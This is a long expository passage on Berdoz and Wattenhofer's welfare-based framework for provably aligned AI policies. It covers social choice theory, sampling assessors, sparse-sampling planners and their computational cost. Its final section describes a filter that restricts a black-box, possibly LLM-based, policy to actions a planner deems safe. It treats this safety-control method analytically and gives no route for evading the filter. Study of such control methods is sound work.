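Suppose the rates have these effects every year. If welfare is the average utility, the low rate scores 6 on the town's scale from 0 to 10 and the high rate scores 5.5. If welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, the low rate scores 2 and the high rate scores 4. A policy that always sets the low rate is therefore aligned, in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sense, under the average rule but misaligned under the worst-off rule.

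### What a utility measures

Economists usually start from preferences. If a person can compare any two states of society, does so consistently and has no sudden jumps in preference, a theorem by Gerard Debreu guarantees that a utility function exists, which gives preferred states higher numbers. There are infinitely many such functions, because any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives another one.

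Utility is ordinal if only the order of its values is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too. Temperature is cardinal in this sense. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but if Tuesday's rise was twice Monday's on one scale, it was also twice Monday's on the other.

Neither kind allows the council to compare Ann with Ben. Restricting everyone to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because people may use the scale differently. Suppose Ann rates everything too harshly, and her utilities should be 0.4 higher, at 0.60 and 0.80. The low rate still has the higher average, since her gain from the high rate is unchanged. But Ben is now the worst-off person under the high rate, at 0.55, so the worst-off rule switches to the low rate.

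If Ann's utilities should be twice as large, at 0.40 and 0.80, the high rate now has the higher average, 0.68 to 0.67. Using the average therefore requires that gains be comparable between people, while using the worst-off rule requires that utility levels be comparable.

### Arrow's theorem and the way around it

A council that refuses to compare people at all has only their rankings. Suppose a third of residents rank the rates low > middle > high, another third middle > high > low, and the rest high > low > middle. Two thirds then prefer low to middle, two thirds prefer middle to high, and two thirds prefer high to low, so every rate loses a majority vote to one of the others.

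In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It ranks all the options, without circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking does too.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
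- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Limiting the rankings that people may have can prevent these circles. If every resident has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, there are no circles, and the median resident's favourite beats every other rate. The last group above breaks this pattern by putting the middle rate last. This limit may work for a vote on a single rate, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer need to rank whole states of society, which don't lie along one line.

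The other way out is to use more information than rankings. Amartya Sen proved that cardinal utilities are not enough if they can't be compared between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains why. When the council compares two states, each person supplies two numbers. By stretching and shifting one person's scale, we can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, so the council learns no more from them than from a ranking. If utilities can be compared between people, we can no longer freely rescale one person's numbers. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* says that, when the aim is to judge welfare, Arrow's impossibility comes from a lack of comparability.

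### Choosing a welfare function

The functions that become possible mostly belong to one family, the power mean:

W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q) / N)^(1/q)

Here N is the number of people, the u's are their utilities and q sets how much weight the formula gives to people with low utility. At q = 1 it is the ordinary average. As q approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the N-th root of all the utilities multiplied together. (Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula has a q-th root instead of an N-th root, which must be a slip.) As q goes to −∞ it becomes the utility of the worst-off person, and as q goes to +∞ that of the best-off. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.50 under the low rate and 0.54 under the high rate. The ranking of the two rates reverses at a q of about 0.38.

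Berdoz and Wattenhofer keep Arrow's conditions, add that everyone must count equally, and list what remains:

| What the council can compare between people | Welfare functions that remain | q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | – |
| Gains and losses | Average | 1 |
| Levels | Worst-off or best-off person | −∞ or +∞ |
| Levels and gains | Average, worst-off or best-off person | 1, −∞ or +∞ |
| Levels, gains and ratios ("twice as satisfied") | Any power mean | Any |

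Roberts (2006) notes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that if only utility levels are comparable, the council could also use the utility of the median resident, or of the resident at any other fixed rank from the bottom. Singling out the worst-off person requires the further condition that people with lower utility count at least as much as people with higher utility. The fourth row also depends on the assumption that residents who are equally satisfied either way have no influence on the choice. Without it, the council could use, say, half the average plus half the lowest utility. Roberts's 1980 theorem that a suitable welfare function exists has a counterexample as originally published, and Hammond (2021) supplied a minor correction in *Roberts’ weak welfarism theorem*.

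Comparing only levels and gains still limits how the council can rank towns. Suppose it considers a town with two residents at 0.5 each as good as one with residents at 0.4 and 0.7. Roberts shows that it must then also consider 0.3 and 0.9 equally good, because doubling each resident's distance from 0.5 only changes the scale. A council that minds large inequalities proportionately more than small ones needs the scale in the last row. Nebel (2024) regards a scale with meaningful ratios between people as the strongest plausible scale for measuring welfare.

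The council also has to say which state of the town corresponds to the welfare floor, because "at least 4 out of 10" means nothing by itself on a scale without a natural zero. It could define the floor as the score the town would get if conditions in its worst recent year lasted forever.

Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. Ann gains 0.20 points from the high rate, and Ben and Cara lose 0.35 between them. Under the average rule, the low rate is better unless a point on Ann's scale is worth more than 1.75 points on theirs, and the council may be confident that people's scales don't differ by that much. Sen makes the same kind of argument about the Emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of the other Romans.

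Roberts points out that if the council has only rankings, it can estimate total utility with the Borda count, the points system implicit in training on human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method favours options that no group strongly objects to.

One argument for the average concerns risk. Suppose the council can either toss a coin that leaves one of two residents at 1 and the other at 0, or leave both at 0.4. Each resident expects 0.5 from the coin toss, so both prefer it. The worst-off rule still selects 0.4 for both, because the coin toss is certain to leave someone at 0. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if people and the decision-maker all maximise expected utility, and the decision-maker never overrides a unanimous preference, its objective must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Beyond Preferences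 in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that AI researchers often appeal to this theorem, but criticises the approach. The theorem doesn't settle the weights, so the council still has to compare people's utilities. The council could also reasonably reject the unanimity condition here, since both residents know that the coin toss will leave one of them at 0.

### Asking a sample of residents

The council can't ask a million people about every future the town might have. Berdoz and Wattenhofer instead question a random sample of residents, whom they call assessors. For the average rule, the chance that n assessors give a figure wrong by ε or more is at most about

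2 × e^(−2nε²)

About 740 assessors are enough to estimate average satisfaction in one state of the town to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and a city ten times as large would need about the same number. (A policy computed from estimates for many states demands far more.)

Rules that favour the badly off need larger samples, because a few very low utilities can change the result. If the lowest possible utility is 0.01, the same precision takes about 17,000 assessors for the geometric mean and 970,000 for q = −1. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so a real survey might need fewer.

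Sampling does not work reliably for the worst-off rule. If one resident is worse off than everyone else, a sample of n out of N people misses that resident with probability 1 − n/N. This probability is 99.9 percent with 740 assessors, and it is still 50 percent if the council questions half the town. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude the rule from their theorems for this reason. The problem is less severe if many people share the worst conditions. If 1,000 residents do, the probability of missing them all is 48 percent with 740 assessors and 5 percent with 3,000.

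A council that cares about the badly off could instead use the utility of the resident one percent from the bottom, which it can estimate from a sample, although this ignores the 10,000 or so people who are worse off. It could also minimise "malfare", a power mean of harms with an exponent of at least 1, which *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) recommends partly for its convenient statistical properties. If each resident's harm is 1 minus their utility and the exponent is 2, malfare is 0.50 under the low rate and 0.47 under the high rate, so the council would choose the high rate. The squared harms all lie between 0 and 1, so their average is as easy to estimate as average utility.

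### What the method assumes about residents

**Fixed preferences.** Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that a resident's utility for a given state never changes, because otherwise nobody could say today how satisfied people would be with a state the town reaches in ten years. But people adapt, so after a decade of low benefits, Ann might give 0.5 to conditions she would once have given 0.3, and the policy would seem to have improved her life. If the council noticed the change, it would have to decide which of her two judgments to use. Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that it isn't clear how to model changing preferences.

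**Honest reports.** Ann can get the high rate by claiming a utility of 0 under the low rate and 1 under the high rate, which moves the averages to 0.53 and 0.75. If Ben and Cara exaggerate just as much in favor of the low rate, the averages become 0.67 and 0.33, and the low rate wins. The reports then show only which rate each person prefers, so the council has lost the information about the size of gains that let it avoid Arrow's theorem.

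Going back to rankings doesn't solve this problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners either makes one person a dictator or sometimes lets someone gain by submitting a false ranking. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a successful lie often requires detailed knowledge of other people's preferences, and under some voting rules it is very hard to compute. If residents only had to name their favourite benefit rate and the council took the median, a resident who likes rates less the further they move from that favourite in either direction could not gain by lying. Exaggerating a utility, however, requires no such knowledge or computation. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list honesty among the properties a rule might have, but don't require it.

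The method in the 2024 paper requires people who can judge whole states of society, and a state includes the condition of every resident and their surroundings. No assessor can take in a million lives, so the council would have to give each assessor a summary, perhaps of their own income, work and local services. Assessors would then be judging the summary, so whoever writes it could influence the scores. They would also be judging futures that the world model predicts rather than lives they have led. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest extending their analysis to people who see only part of a state.

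**A fixed population.** If the list of people never changes, a policy can't raise the average by driving out the unemployed, because those who leave still count. But over the decades that a discounted sum covers, people are born, die and move in. A council that counted whoever was present would have to choose again between a sum and an average. Three million people at a utility of 0.21 have a higher sum than one million at 0.60. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the extreme form of this result the repugnant conclusion. One remedy is to subtract a critical level from each person's utility before adding. With a level of 0.3, the smaller town has a much higher total. However, the council would need to know which utility marks a decent life, which is more information than even the last row of the table provides.

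### Combining policies without comparing utilities

In *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), each resident instead ranks entire policies. There are infinitely many policies, so the method describes each one by how often it would put the town in each situation and take each action there. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat faces. A policy's rank for Ann is the share of the shape's volume occupied by policies she likes less. Doubling her utilities or adding 0.4 to them changes none of her ranks.

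The council could then choose the policy whose lowest ranking by any resident is as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every resident prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of all policies. For example, if a town has one situation and three residents who each object to a different rate, a policy that picks each rate a third of the time is preferred by each resident to 44 percent of policies. No other policy does as well for all three. Another version gives groups veto power in proportion to their size, so 40 percent of residents can block a policy if they all prefer the same 60 percent of policies to it.

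In a simulation, an inspector could check only one of five warehouses at a time, and ten people cared about different warehouses. The Gini index of inequality, which is zero when everyone does equally well, was 0.20 under the average rule, 0.21 under the worst-off rule and 0.06 under the rule that maximises the lowest rank.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method. The simulated people's penalties had different scales, and the index removed those differences by measuring how well each person did relative to their own best and worst policies. But if a larger penalty represents a larger real loss, it should count for more, as it did under the average rule. For example, a policy might rank the same for a resident facing eviction and one facing a slightly higher tax bill, even though the first would lose far more.

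Ranks also depend on which policies are possible. Adding a fourth rate that nobody wants would change the volumes and perhaps the winner, so the method gives up Arrow's condition that society's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The bigger problem for a safety guarantee is that ranks, like raters' comparisons, don't show whether any policy is good enough, so the method can't replace the welfare floor. Alamdari and colleagues add that the method needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions, and the town has a million residents.

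### Rights and procedure

All these methods judge a policy by how satisfied it leaves people, or by how they rank its results. Suppose the town can stop Ann's benefit either after a hearing or without one, and everyone's utility is the same in both cases. A welfare function gives the two the same score. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework, anything other than utility can at most break a tie. Blackorby and Bossert accept that liberty and autonomy matter only as far as they contribute to well-being. They argue that if one state is better than another, it should be better for somebody, since otherwise the council risks making gestures that help no one.

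A right is supposed to protect a person even when ignoring it would make other people better off by more than that person loses. Sen showed that rights can even conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, Prude and Lewd each have the right to decide whether to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Lewd's right makes "Lewd reads it" better than "nobody reads it", and Prude's right makes "nobody reads it" better than "Prude reads it". Yet both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so every option is worse than one of the others. Some critics reply that Sen's way of formalising a right is wrong.

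Adding a term for rights to the welfare formula is difficult. According to Roberts, if the council can't compare levels of satisfaction between people, it can't combine welfare with other considerations in one ranking, even if it is willing to override unanimous preferences. If it can compare only levels, it still can't give each consideration an independent weight.

Limiting the policy's actions is simpler than writing rights into the formula. The council decides which decisions to delegate, so it can remove any action that would violate a right before anyone calculates welfare. For the town's policy, this might mean that no rate may fall below a legal minimum, even if a lower one would benefit the average resident. This approach works less well for procedural rights, such as a hearing or a statement of reasons, because a policy that only outputs a rate can't provide either.

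## Computing a policy that is provably close to the best

Once the council has a welfare function and a list of permitted rates, it could compute the best rate directly, without the black box. The council would know what the policy was optimising for, because it would have written the objective itself. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that this can work in principle if the world model is accurate enough. Their safeguard for black-box policies relies on the same calculation, so it is worth following in detail, even though it turns out to be hopelessly impractical for the town.

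### The town as a decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. So if people who have been out of work for three years find jobs more slowly than people who lost theirs last month, the state has to record how long each person has been out of work.

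In a social Markov decision process, the reward is the welfare of the state that society moves to, averaged over the possible next states:

r(s, a) = average of W(s′), with s′ drawn from p(s′ | s, a)

For the town, the welfare function W is the plain average, and the actions are the three benefit rates. The expected discounted welfare of a policy π that starts in state s is

𝒲(π, s) = average of [W(s₁) + γW(s₂) + γ²W(s₃) + …]

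where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of the town in the following years, and the average covers everything that chance might bring while π sets the rates. This is the town's score from 0 to 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that it equals the value function of an ordinary Markov decision process, so they can reuse decades of results about those.

A policy is probably approximately aligned (PAA) if, from any state s, with probability at least 1 − δ,

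𝒲(π, s) ≥ (the highest 𝒲 that any policy can achieve from s) − ε

The name comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework from the 1980s for proving that a program has learned something. The policy draws random samples before each choice, and δ is the chance that these samples mislead it. 𝒲 already averages over bad luck in the town itself, such as a recession.

Setting ε = 1 for the town gives a loose tolerance. If the best policy would keep average satisfaction at 0.60 forever, a policy that keeps it at 0.50 passes, and that difference could mean 100,000 residents going from complete satisfaction to none. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cara, always setting the low rate scored 6 and always setting the high rate scored 5.5. If 6 is the best possible score, both policies are approximately aligned. A policy that is close to the best can also still do badly, because after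 a disaster the best achievable score might be 2.

### The existence theorem

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a computable PAA policy exists for any ε above 0 and any δ, including δ = 0, if the following holds for every state and every action:

KL(p ‖ p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

The left side is the KL divergence between the true probabilities p and the world model's probabilities p̂. ΔW is the range of total welfare, which is 10 for the town. The limit is therefore

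1² × 0.1⁴ / (8 × 10²) = 0.0001 / 800 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ nats

Suppose the town's largest employer has a 10 percent chance of closing next year, and nothing else is uncertain. The model would have to estimate that chance at between about 9.985 and 10.015 percent. If it gave the closure a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite. The condition must also hold in states the town has never been in, and for rates no sensible council would set in them. Whether anyone could build such a model is a separate question.

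### How the planner chooses a rate

To prove that such a policy exists, Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct one. They start from sparse sampling, a planning method for problems with too many states to list. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) introduced the method. A planner could draw a tree of every possible future, with a branch for each action and each state that might follow, but the paper proves that a random tree covering only a vanishing fraction of the full one is enough to find a near-optimal action. The original method takes the true probabilities and rewards as given, whereas Berdoz and Wattenhofer's 2024 version allows for an imperfect model and for the opinions of a sample of residents.

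Each year, the planner estimates the value of each rate in this way:

- It draws K possible next years from the world model, asks n assessors how satisfied they would be in each, and averages the results.
- It draws another C possible next years. From each of these it repeats the whole procedure, looking one year less far ahead, and keeps the value of the best rate it finds there.
- It adds γ times the average of those later values to the average satisfaction next year.

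When the planner reaches its look-ahead limit of H years, it counts everything beyond as zero. It then works back to the present and sets the rate with the highest estimate. In symbols, with Q̂ for the estimated value of a rate and V̂ for the value of the best rate,

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = (average welfare in K sampled next states) + γ × (average of V̂ₕ₋₁ in C sampled next states)

V̂ₕ(s) = the largest Q̂ₕ(s, a) over all actions a, and Q̂₀ = 0

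Here is a tiny version with two rates, a look-ahead of two years and two sampled futures for each rate (used for both averages, to keep it short):

| Rate this year | Satisfaction next year | Best achievable the year after | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 and 0.60 | 0.62 and 0.60 | 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.61 = 1.16 |
| High | 0.66 and 0.64 | 0.50 and 0.42 | 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.46 = 1.06 |

A planner that planned only one year ahead would set the high rate, because 0.65 is more than 0.61. If it planned two years ahead, it would account for the reserves running down and set the low rate.

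### Why its choices are close to the best

The proof tracks how errors in single samples affect the final choice. The town's numbers make it easier to see where the condition on the world model comes from.

Samples can be unrepresentative. The bound that gave the number of assessors for a survey also gives K, the number of sampled years. For the assessors, the proof adds a correction because they come from a town with a finite population. The later values range up to 10 instead of 1, and the planner multiplies them by 0.9, so their errors can be nine times as large. The planner needs 81 times as many samples to compensate, so the proof sets C = 81K.

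More samples cannot correct a wrong model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that if the KL divergence between the modeled and true distributions is at most d, the model's average for any quantity differs from the true average by at most the quantity's range times √(2d). At the largest d the theorem allows, √(2d) is 0.0005. Next year's satisfaction plus the discounted value of all later years has a range of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so one step of look-ahead can be wrong by up to 0.005.

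These errors build up through the tree. The error at each level is its own 0.005 plus 0.9 times the error from the level below, so the total stays below 0.005 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.05. The chance of failure grows much faster, because an estimate is reliable only if all the estimates beneath it are, and each level has 3C times as many as the one above. With the values of C and H calculated below, each estimate's chance of failure must be below one in 10⁷¹³.

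Finally, the planner picks whichever rate looks best. If it overrates one rate by 0.05 and underrates the best one by 0.05, it may choose a rate that is 0.1 worse. It could do this every year, for a total discounted loss of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, which equals ε. So at 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ nats, the model's errors alone could use up the whole tolerance.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a standard argument called the simulation lemma gives a looser one. Let t be the largest error in the model's probability for any event. Each year simulated with the model adds an error of at most 10t to the value of what follows, so over all years the model's score for any fixed policy is off by at most 100t. The best policy in the model is therefore at most 200t worse than the truly best policy. This gap stays within 1 if t is at most 0.005, which a KL divergence of at most 5 ×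 10⁻⁵ guarantees. This limit is 400 times looser than the theorem's, and it allows the model's probability that the employer closes to be anywhere between about 9.7 and 10.3 percent. The argument assumes that the planner finds the best policy in the model exactly. If the planner samples, its own errors would use up part of the tolerance.

### What it would cost the town

Suppose the world model is perfect, which leaves the whole tolerance for the planner's own errors. The proof divides the 0.005 allowed at each level equally between four sources: the choice of assessors, the K samples, the C samples and the years beyond the look-ahead. Each gets an allowance of β, and the other figures follow from that:

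| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance β | (1 − γ)²ε / 8 = 0.01 / 8 | 0.00125 |
| Look-ahead H | ln 0.00125 / ln 0.9 = 63.4, rounded up | 64 years |
| Samples K | (1/β²) × [63 × ln(63 × 3/β²) + ln(2,400/δ)] = 640,000 × 1,183 | 7.6 × 10⁸ |
| Samples C | 81 × K | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Calls to the model | (3C)⁶⁴ = (1.84 × 10¹¹)⁶⁴ | about 10⁷²¹ |
| Assessors n | N / (1 + N/2K) = 1,000,000 / 1.00066 | about 999,340 |

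The 2,400 is 24 × 100 because the calculation requires reliable estimates for the first 100 yearly decisions. It treats everything after them as lost, but discounting makes that loss negligible.

If every atom in the observable universe had made a billion billion calls a second since the Big Bang, the total would be less than 10¹¹⁶. The planner could skip the C samples at the last level, since it multiplies their value by zero, but this would only reduce the count to about 10⁷¹⁹. One step of the published proof also has K where C should be. The printed formula still gives a large enough K for the town, and even the smallest K that the corrected step allows would require about 10⁷¹⁰ calls.

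The number of assessors is high because β is small. About 740 residents were enough to estimate average satisfaction in one state to within 0.05. Reducing the error 40-fold, to 0.00125, takes 1,600 times as many people, or about 1.2 million. That is more than the town has, and correcting for the town's finite size brings the number to just below the whole population. Each assessor would also have to judge every sampled future. For next year alone, the three rates require 3K, or 2.3 billion, futures, which would take 72 years to judge at one per second without a break.

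The resources needed depend mostly on the required accuracy and very little on the required confidence. Reducing δ from 5 percent to one in a million raises K by only 1 percent. With δ = 0, the guarantee is that the shortfall, averaged over the planner's own random draws, never exceeds ε. This raises the look-ahead to 66 years and the calls to about 10⁷⁵⁸. Even if the council accepted an ε of 5, half the scale, it would need about 10⁴⁷³ calls and 974,000 assessors.

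An imperfect model makes the calculation longer because it leaves less tolerance for sampling error. The effect of model error grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so a model with a quarter of the permitted divergence uses up half of the tolerance. The look-ahead then becomes 71 years, and the number of calls becomes about 10⁸⁴⁸.

### Computable but not feasible

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy computable if the number of model calls and the amount of feedback it needs don't depend on the number of possible states. This differs from the standard meaning in computer science, where a problem is computable if some program can solve it in finite time. They reserve "efficient" for policies whose required model calls and feedback grow at most polynomially as the tolerances shrink, and say they are not yet concerned with those.

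Sparse sampling is a real advance because the number of calls it needs does not depend on the number of states. If a state recorded only whether each of the town's million residents had a job, there would be 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 300,000 digits, and no method could visit them all. Sparse sampling needs a number of calls with about 720 digits. A council could never finish either calculation, so the theorem shows that a provably aligned policy can exist but does not provide one that anybody could run.

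### Fewer states or a shorter horizon

A council could get a feasible calculation by describing the town much more coarsely. With ten levels each of unemployment, reserves and benefit claims, there are 1,000 states. The planner can then estimate the value of each rate in each state once and reuse it, instead of growing a new tree every time. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the number of samples needed is then proportional to

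(number of states × number of actions) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

For the town, this is 3,000 / 0.001, or three million, before constants and logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives a method that uses nearly the fewest samples possible for problems of this kind.

If the model's probabilities are available as a table, the council doesn't need samples. It can start with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly update each value from the values of the states that might follow. One pass takes 1,000 × 3 × 1,000, or three million, multiplications, and after 100 passes the resulting policy is within 0.005 of the best one in the model. A laptop could do this in about a second. Rawat finds that where exact calculation is possible, it generally matches or beats learning from samples.

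The survey of residents becomes manageable too. If the estimated satisfaction in each state is within 0.025 of the truth, the resulting policy loses at most 0.5, half of the tolerance. About 8,500 assessors would be enough to reach this accuracy for all 1,000 states at once with 95 percent confidence. Each would need about 17 hours to assess all 1,000 descriptions at one a minute.

The drawback is a cruder model. It treats two towns with the same unemployment, reserves and claims as the same state, even if one is about to lose its largest employer. The calculation would find a nearly optimal policy for the 1,000-state model, and any difference between that model and the town would count as model error.

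A lower discount factor also helps, though not enough. With γ = 0.5, the welfare scale runs from 0 to 2, and the same relative tolerance is an ε of 0.2. The limit on the model's error rises to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ nats, which is 625 times looser, and the look-ahead drops to eight years. The planner still needs about 10⁵⁵ calls and 840,000 assessors. Satisfaction ten years after the first year would also carry only 0.1 percent of the first year's weight, compared with 35 percent at γ = 0.9. Emptying the reserves in a decade would therefore barely lower a policy's score, yet that is the kind of harm the council most wants to prevent. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that their bounds are poor when γ is close to 1 and expect this to be hard to improve, because the future is hard to foresee.

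### Cheaper planners

Nobody seems to have published a tighter version of the 2024 bounds, but other researchers have improved sparse sampling itself. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes two early refinements. One chooses where to sample based on the results so far, and the other skips branches that provably can't contain the best action. Both can greatly reduce computation on favourable problems. In the worst case, however, a planner that can only draw samples from a simulator needs an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the look-ahead. Avoiding this requires more information about the problem.

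Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, use such extra knowledge. A tree grows so fast because the planner draws new futures for every rate in every imagined year. Their planner draws one pool of futures for each year ahead and evaluates every rate against the same pool, giving more weight to the futures that the rate makes more likely. To do this, it has to be able to calculate how likely each future is, or at least approximate it. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of model calls is then

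R²D²T⁵ / ε²

where T is the look-ahead, R is the largest possible reward in a year and D measures overlap. D is the largest factor by which any future can be more likely after a particular rate than it is in the shared pool. In this formula ε is the permitted loss from a single decision, which for the town would be 0.1, because a loss of 0.1 every year adds up to 1. With R = 1 and T = 64, the number of calls is about 10¹¹ × D². If D were 10, the planner would need about 10¹³ calls, which is a large calculation but a possible one.

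The saving depends on D staying small. If the high rate empties the reserves and the low rate fills them, the two rates lead to very different futures, and few samples in the pool are useful for both. In one of Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's examples, D can grow like T raised to the number of state dimensions. For a town described by three indicators, that would make D about 260,000 and the number of calls about 10²². The bound would be far worse than the original tree's if the town were described resident by resident.

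The new planner did well in simulated control problems. In one with an eight-dimensional state, it planned up to 50 steps ahead in at most 0.7 seconds per decision and matched or beat tree-based planners that were given up to a second. But the guarantee assumes that the simulator is correct and the rewards are known, so it doesn't cover errors in the town's model or errors from sampling assessors. Someone would have to combine the guarantee with the 2024 proof before a council could use it.

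Berdoz and Wattenhofer expect a more efficient planner to solve only part of the problem, since it wouldn't make the world model more accurate. They doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions, because the policies would only maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They therefore use the same estimates for the less demanding task of ruling out actions that might do lasting damage.

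## Restricting a black-box policy to provably safe actions

Berdoz and Wattenhofer let a black-box policy make the decisions and use their planner only to filter them. The policy could be a system built on a large language model, and it can have any objective.

A state is destructive if no policy could achieve an expected future welfare of at least ω from there. Such a state can look fine at first. If the town spends all its reserves on a generous benefit, average satisfaction might be 0.66 that year and never exceed 0.30 afterwards. The highest achievable welfare from then on is 3 out of 10. If the floor is ω = 5, which corresponds to an average satisfaction of 0.50 forever, the town is in a destructive state.

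A policy is δ-ω-safe if, in every state, each action it might take satisfies the following condition with probability at least 1 − δ:

average over next states s′ of (the highest 𝒲 that any policy can achieve from s′) ≥ ω

As with PAA policies, δ covers only the planner's sampling mistakes, not the town's own bad luck.

### Filtering the policy's choices

Each year, the method works like this:

1. The planner estimates the value of each rate.
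2. A filter keeps the rates with an estimate of at least γω + U_max + α. U_max is the highest possible utility, and α is a margin for error.
3. The filter sets the probability of every other rate to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. If the policy gives no probability to any of the remaining rates, it stops.

For the town, γω + U_max is 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5. With an α of 0.25, the cut-off is 5.75, and a year might look like this:

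| Rate | Estimated value | Policy's probability | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.0 | 10% | 25% |
| Middle | 5.9 | 30% | 75% |
| High | 5.4 | 60% | 0% |

The low and middle rates had a combined probability Π of 0.4, so the filter divides each rate's probability by 0.4. The formula printed in the 2024 paper divides by 1 − Π instead, which would give 17 and 50 percent, and these don't add up to 100. This must be a mistake, but it doesn't affect the theorem, because the definition of a safe policy depends only on which actions the policy might choose.

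### Where the cut-off comes from

The true value of a rate a in state s is

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average best achievable 𝒲 from the next state)

where r is next year's expected satisfaction. The rate is safe if the average in brackets is at least ω, which is the same as saying that Q\* is at least γω + r. Since r can't be higher than U_max, a Q\* of at least γω + U_max is enough. The filter has only an estimate of Q\*, but the proof shows that this estimate is within α of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding α to the cut-off allows for the error.

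Replacing r with U_max makes the filter stricter than the definition. If average satisfaction next year will be 0.60, a rate passes only if it leaves an achievable score of about 5.44, even when α is zero.

With the town's discount factor, three rates and plain-average welfare, the margin is

α = 200d′ + 10√L × [√(1/n − 1/N) + 1/√(2K) + 9/√(2C)] + 10 × 0.9^H

L = ln(12 × (3C)^(H−1) / δ)

- 200d′ allows for a wrong world model. If d is the largest KL divergence between the true and modelled probabilities for any state and rate, d′ is √(d/2) when d is small.
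- √(1/n − 1/N) allows for asking only n of the N residents, and is zero if the council asks everyone.
- 1/√(2K) allows for estimating next year's satisfaction from K simulated years.
- 9/√(2C) allows for estimating everything after that from C simulated years, where errors can be nine times as large.
- 10 × 0.9^H allows for the years beyond the planner's look-ahead of H years.
- √L multiplies the sampling errors because the planner relies on a whole tree of estimates, and any of them could be wrong.

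This theorem holds for any model and any number of samples, whereas the theorem about near-optimal policies required a very accurate model. However, a worse model or a smaller sample makes α larger, so the filter blocks more actions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that with a sufficiently inaccurate model, the safe policy would be useless because it would never act.

### How much error the town can afford

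No estimate can be higher than 10, so the filter blocks every rate once α exceeds 4.5. The model term alone reaches 4.5 at a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats. If the town's largest employer has a 10 percent chance of closing, the model's probability must be between about 8.7 and 11.4 percent to stay within that limit. The limit is about 8,000 times looser than the one for a near-optimal policy with ε = 1.

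But an estimate of 10 means that everyone will be perfectly satisfied forever. If the town can achieve an average satisfaction of at most 0.60, the best rate has a value of 6 and α can be at most 0.5. The limit on the model's error then falls to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ nats, and the estimated chance of closure has to be between about 9.85 and 10.15 percent. Lowering the floor to ω = 2 would raise the limit to 5 × 10⁻⁴ nats and allow estimates from about 9 to 11 percent, but the council would then be accepting a future in which average satisfaction is never better than 0.20.

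Even with a perfect model, the planner must look far ahead. Because it counts the years beyond H as zero, its estimates can't exceed 10 × (1 − 0.9^H), while α includes another 10 × 0.9^H. For any rate to pass, 20 × 0.9^H must be at most 4.5, so H must be at least 15 years. Once sampling error is included, the planner needs at least about 10¹⁰⁸ calls to the model, with a look-ahead of 16 years, even if every resident answers the survey. For the town that can reach only 0.60, it needs more than 10³⁰⁰ calls.

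The margin is larger than necessary. Counting distant years as zero can only make an estimate too low, which never lets an unsafe rate through, so α doesn't need its last term. Dropping that term reduces the minimum look-ahead to eight years and the number of calls to about 10⁶⁰. The model term is also twice as large as it needs to be, and halving it would raise the first limit from 0.001 to 0.004 nats.

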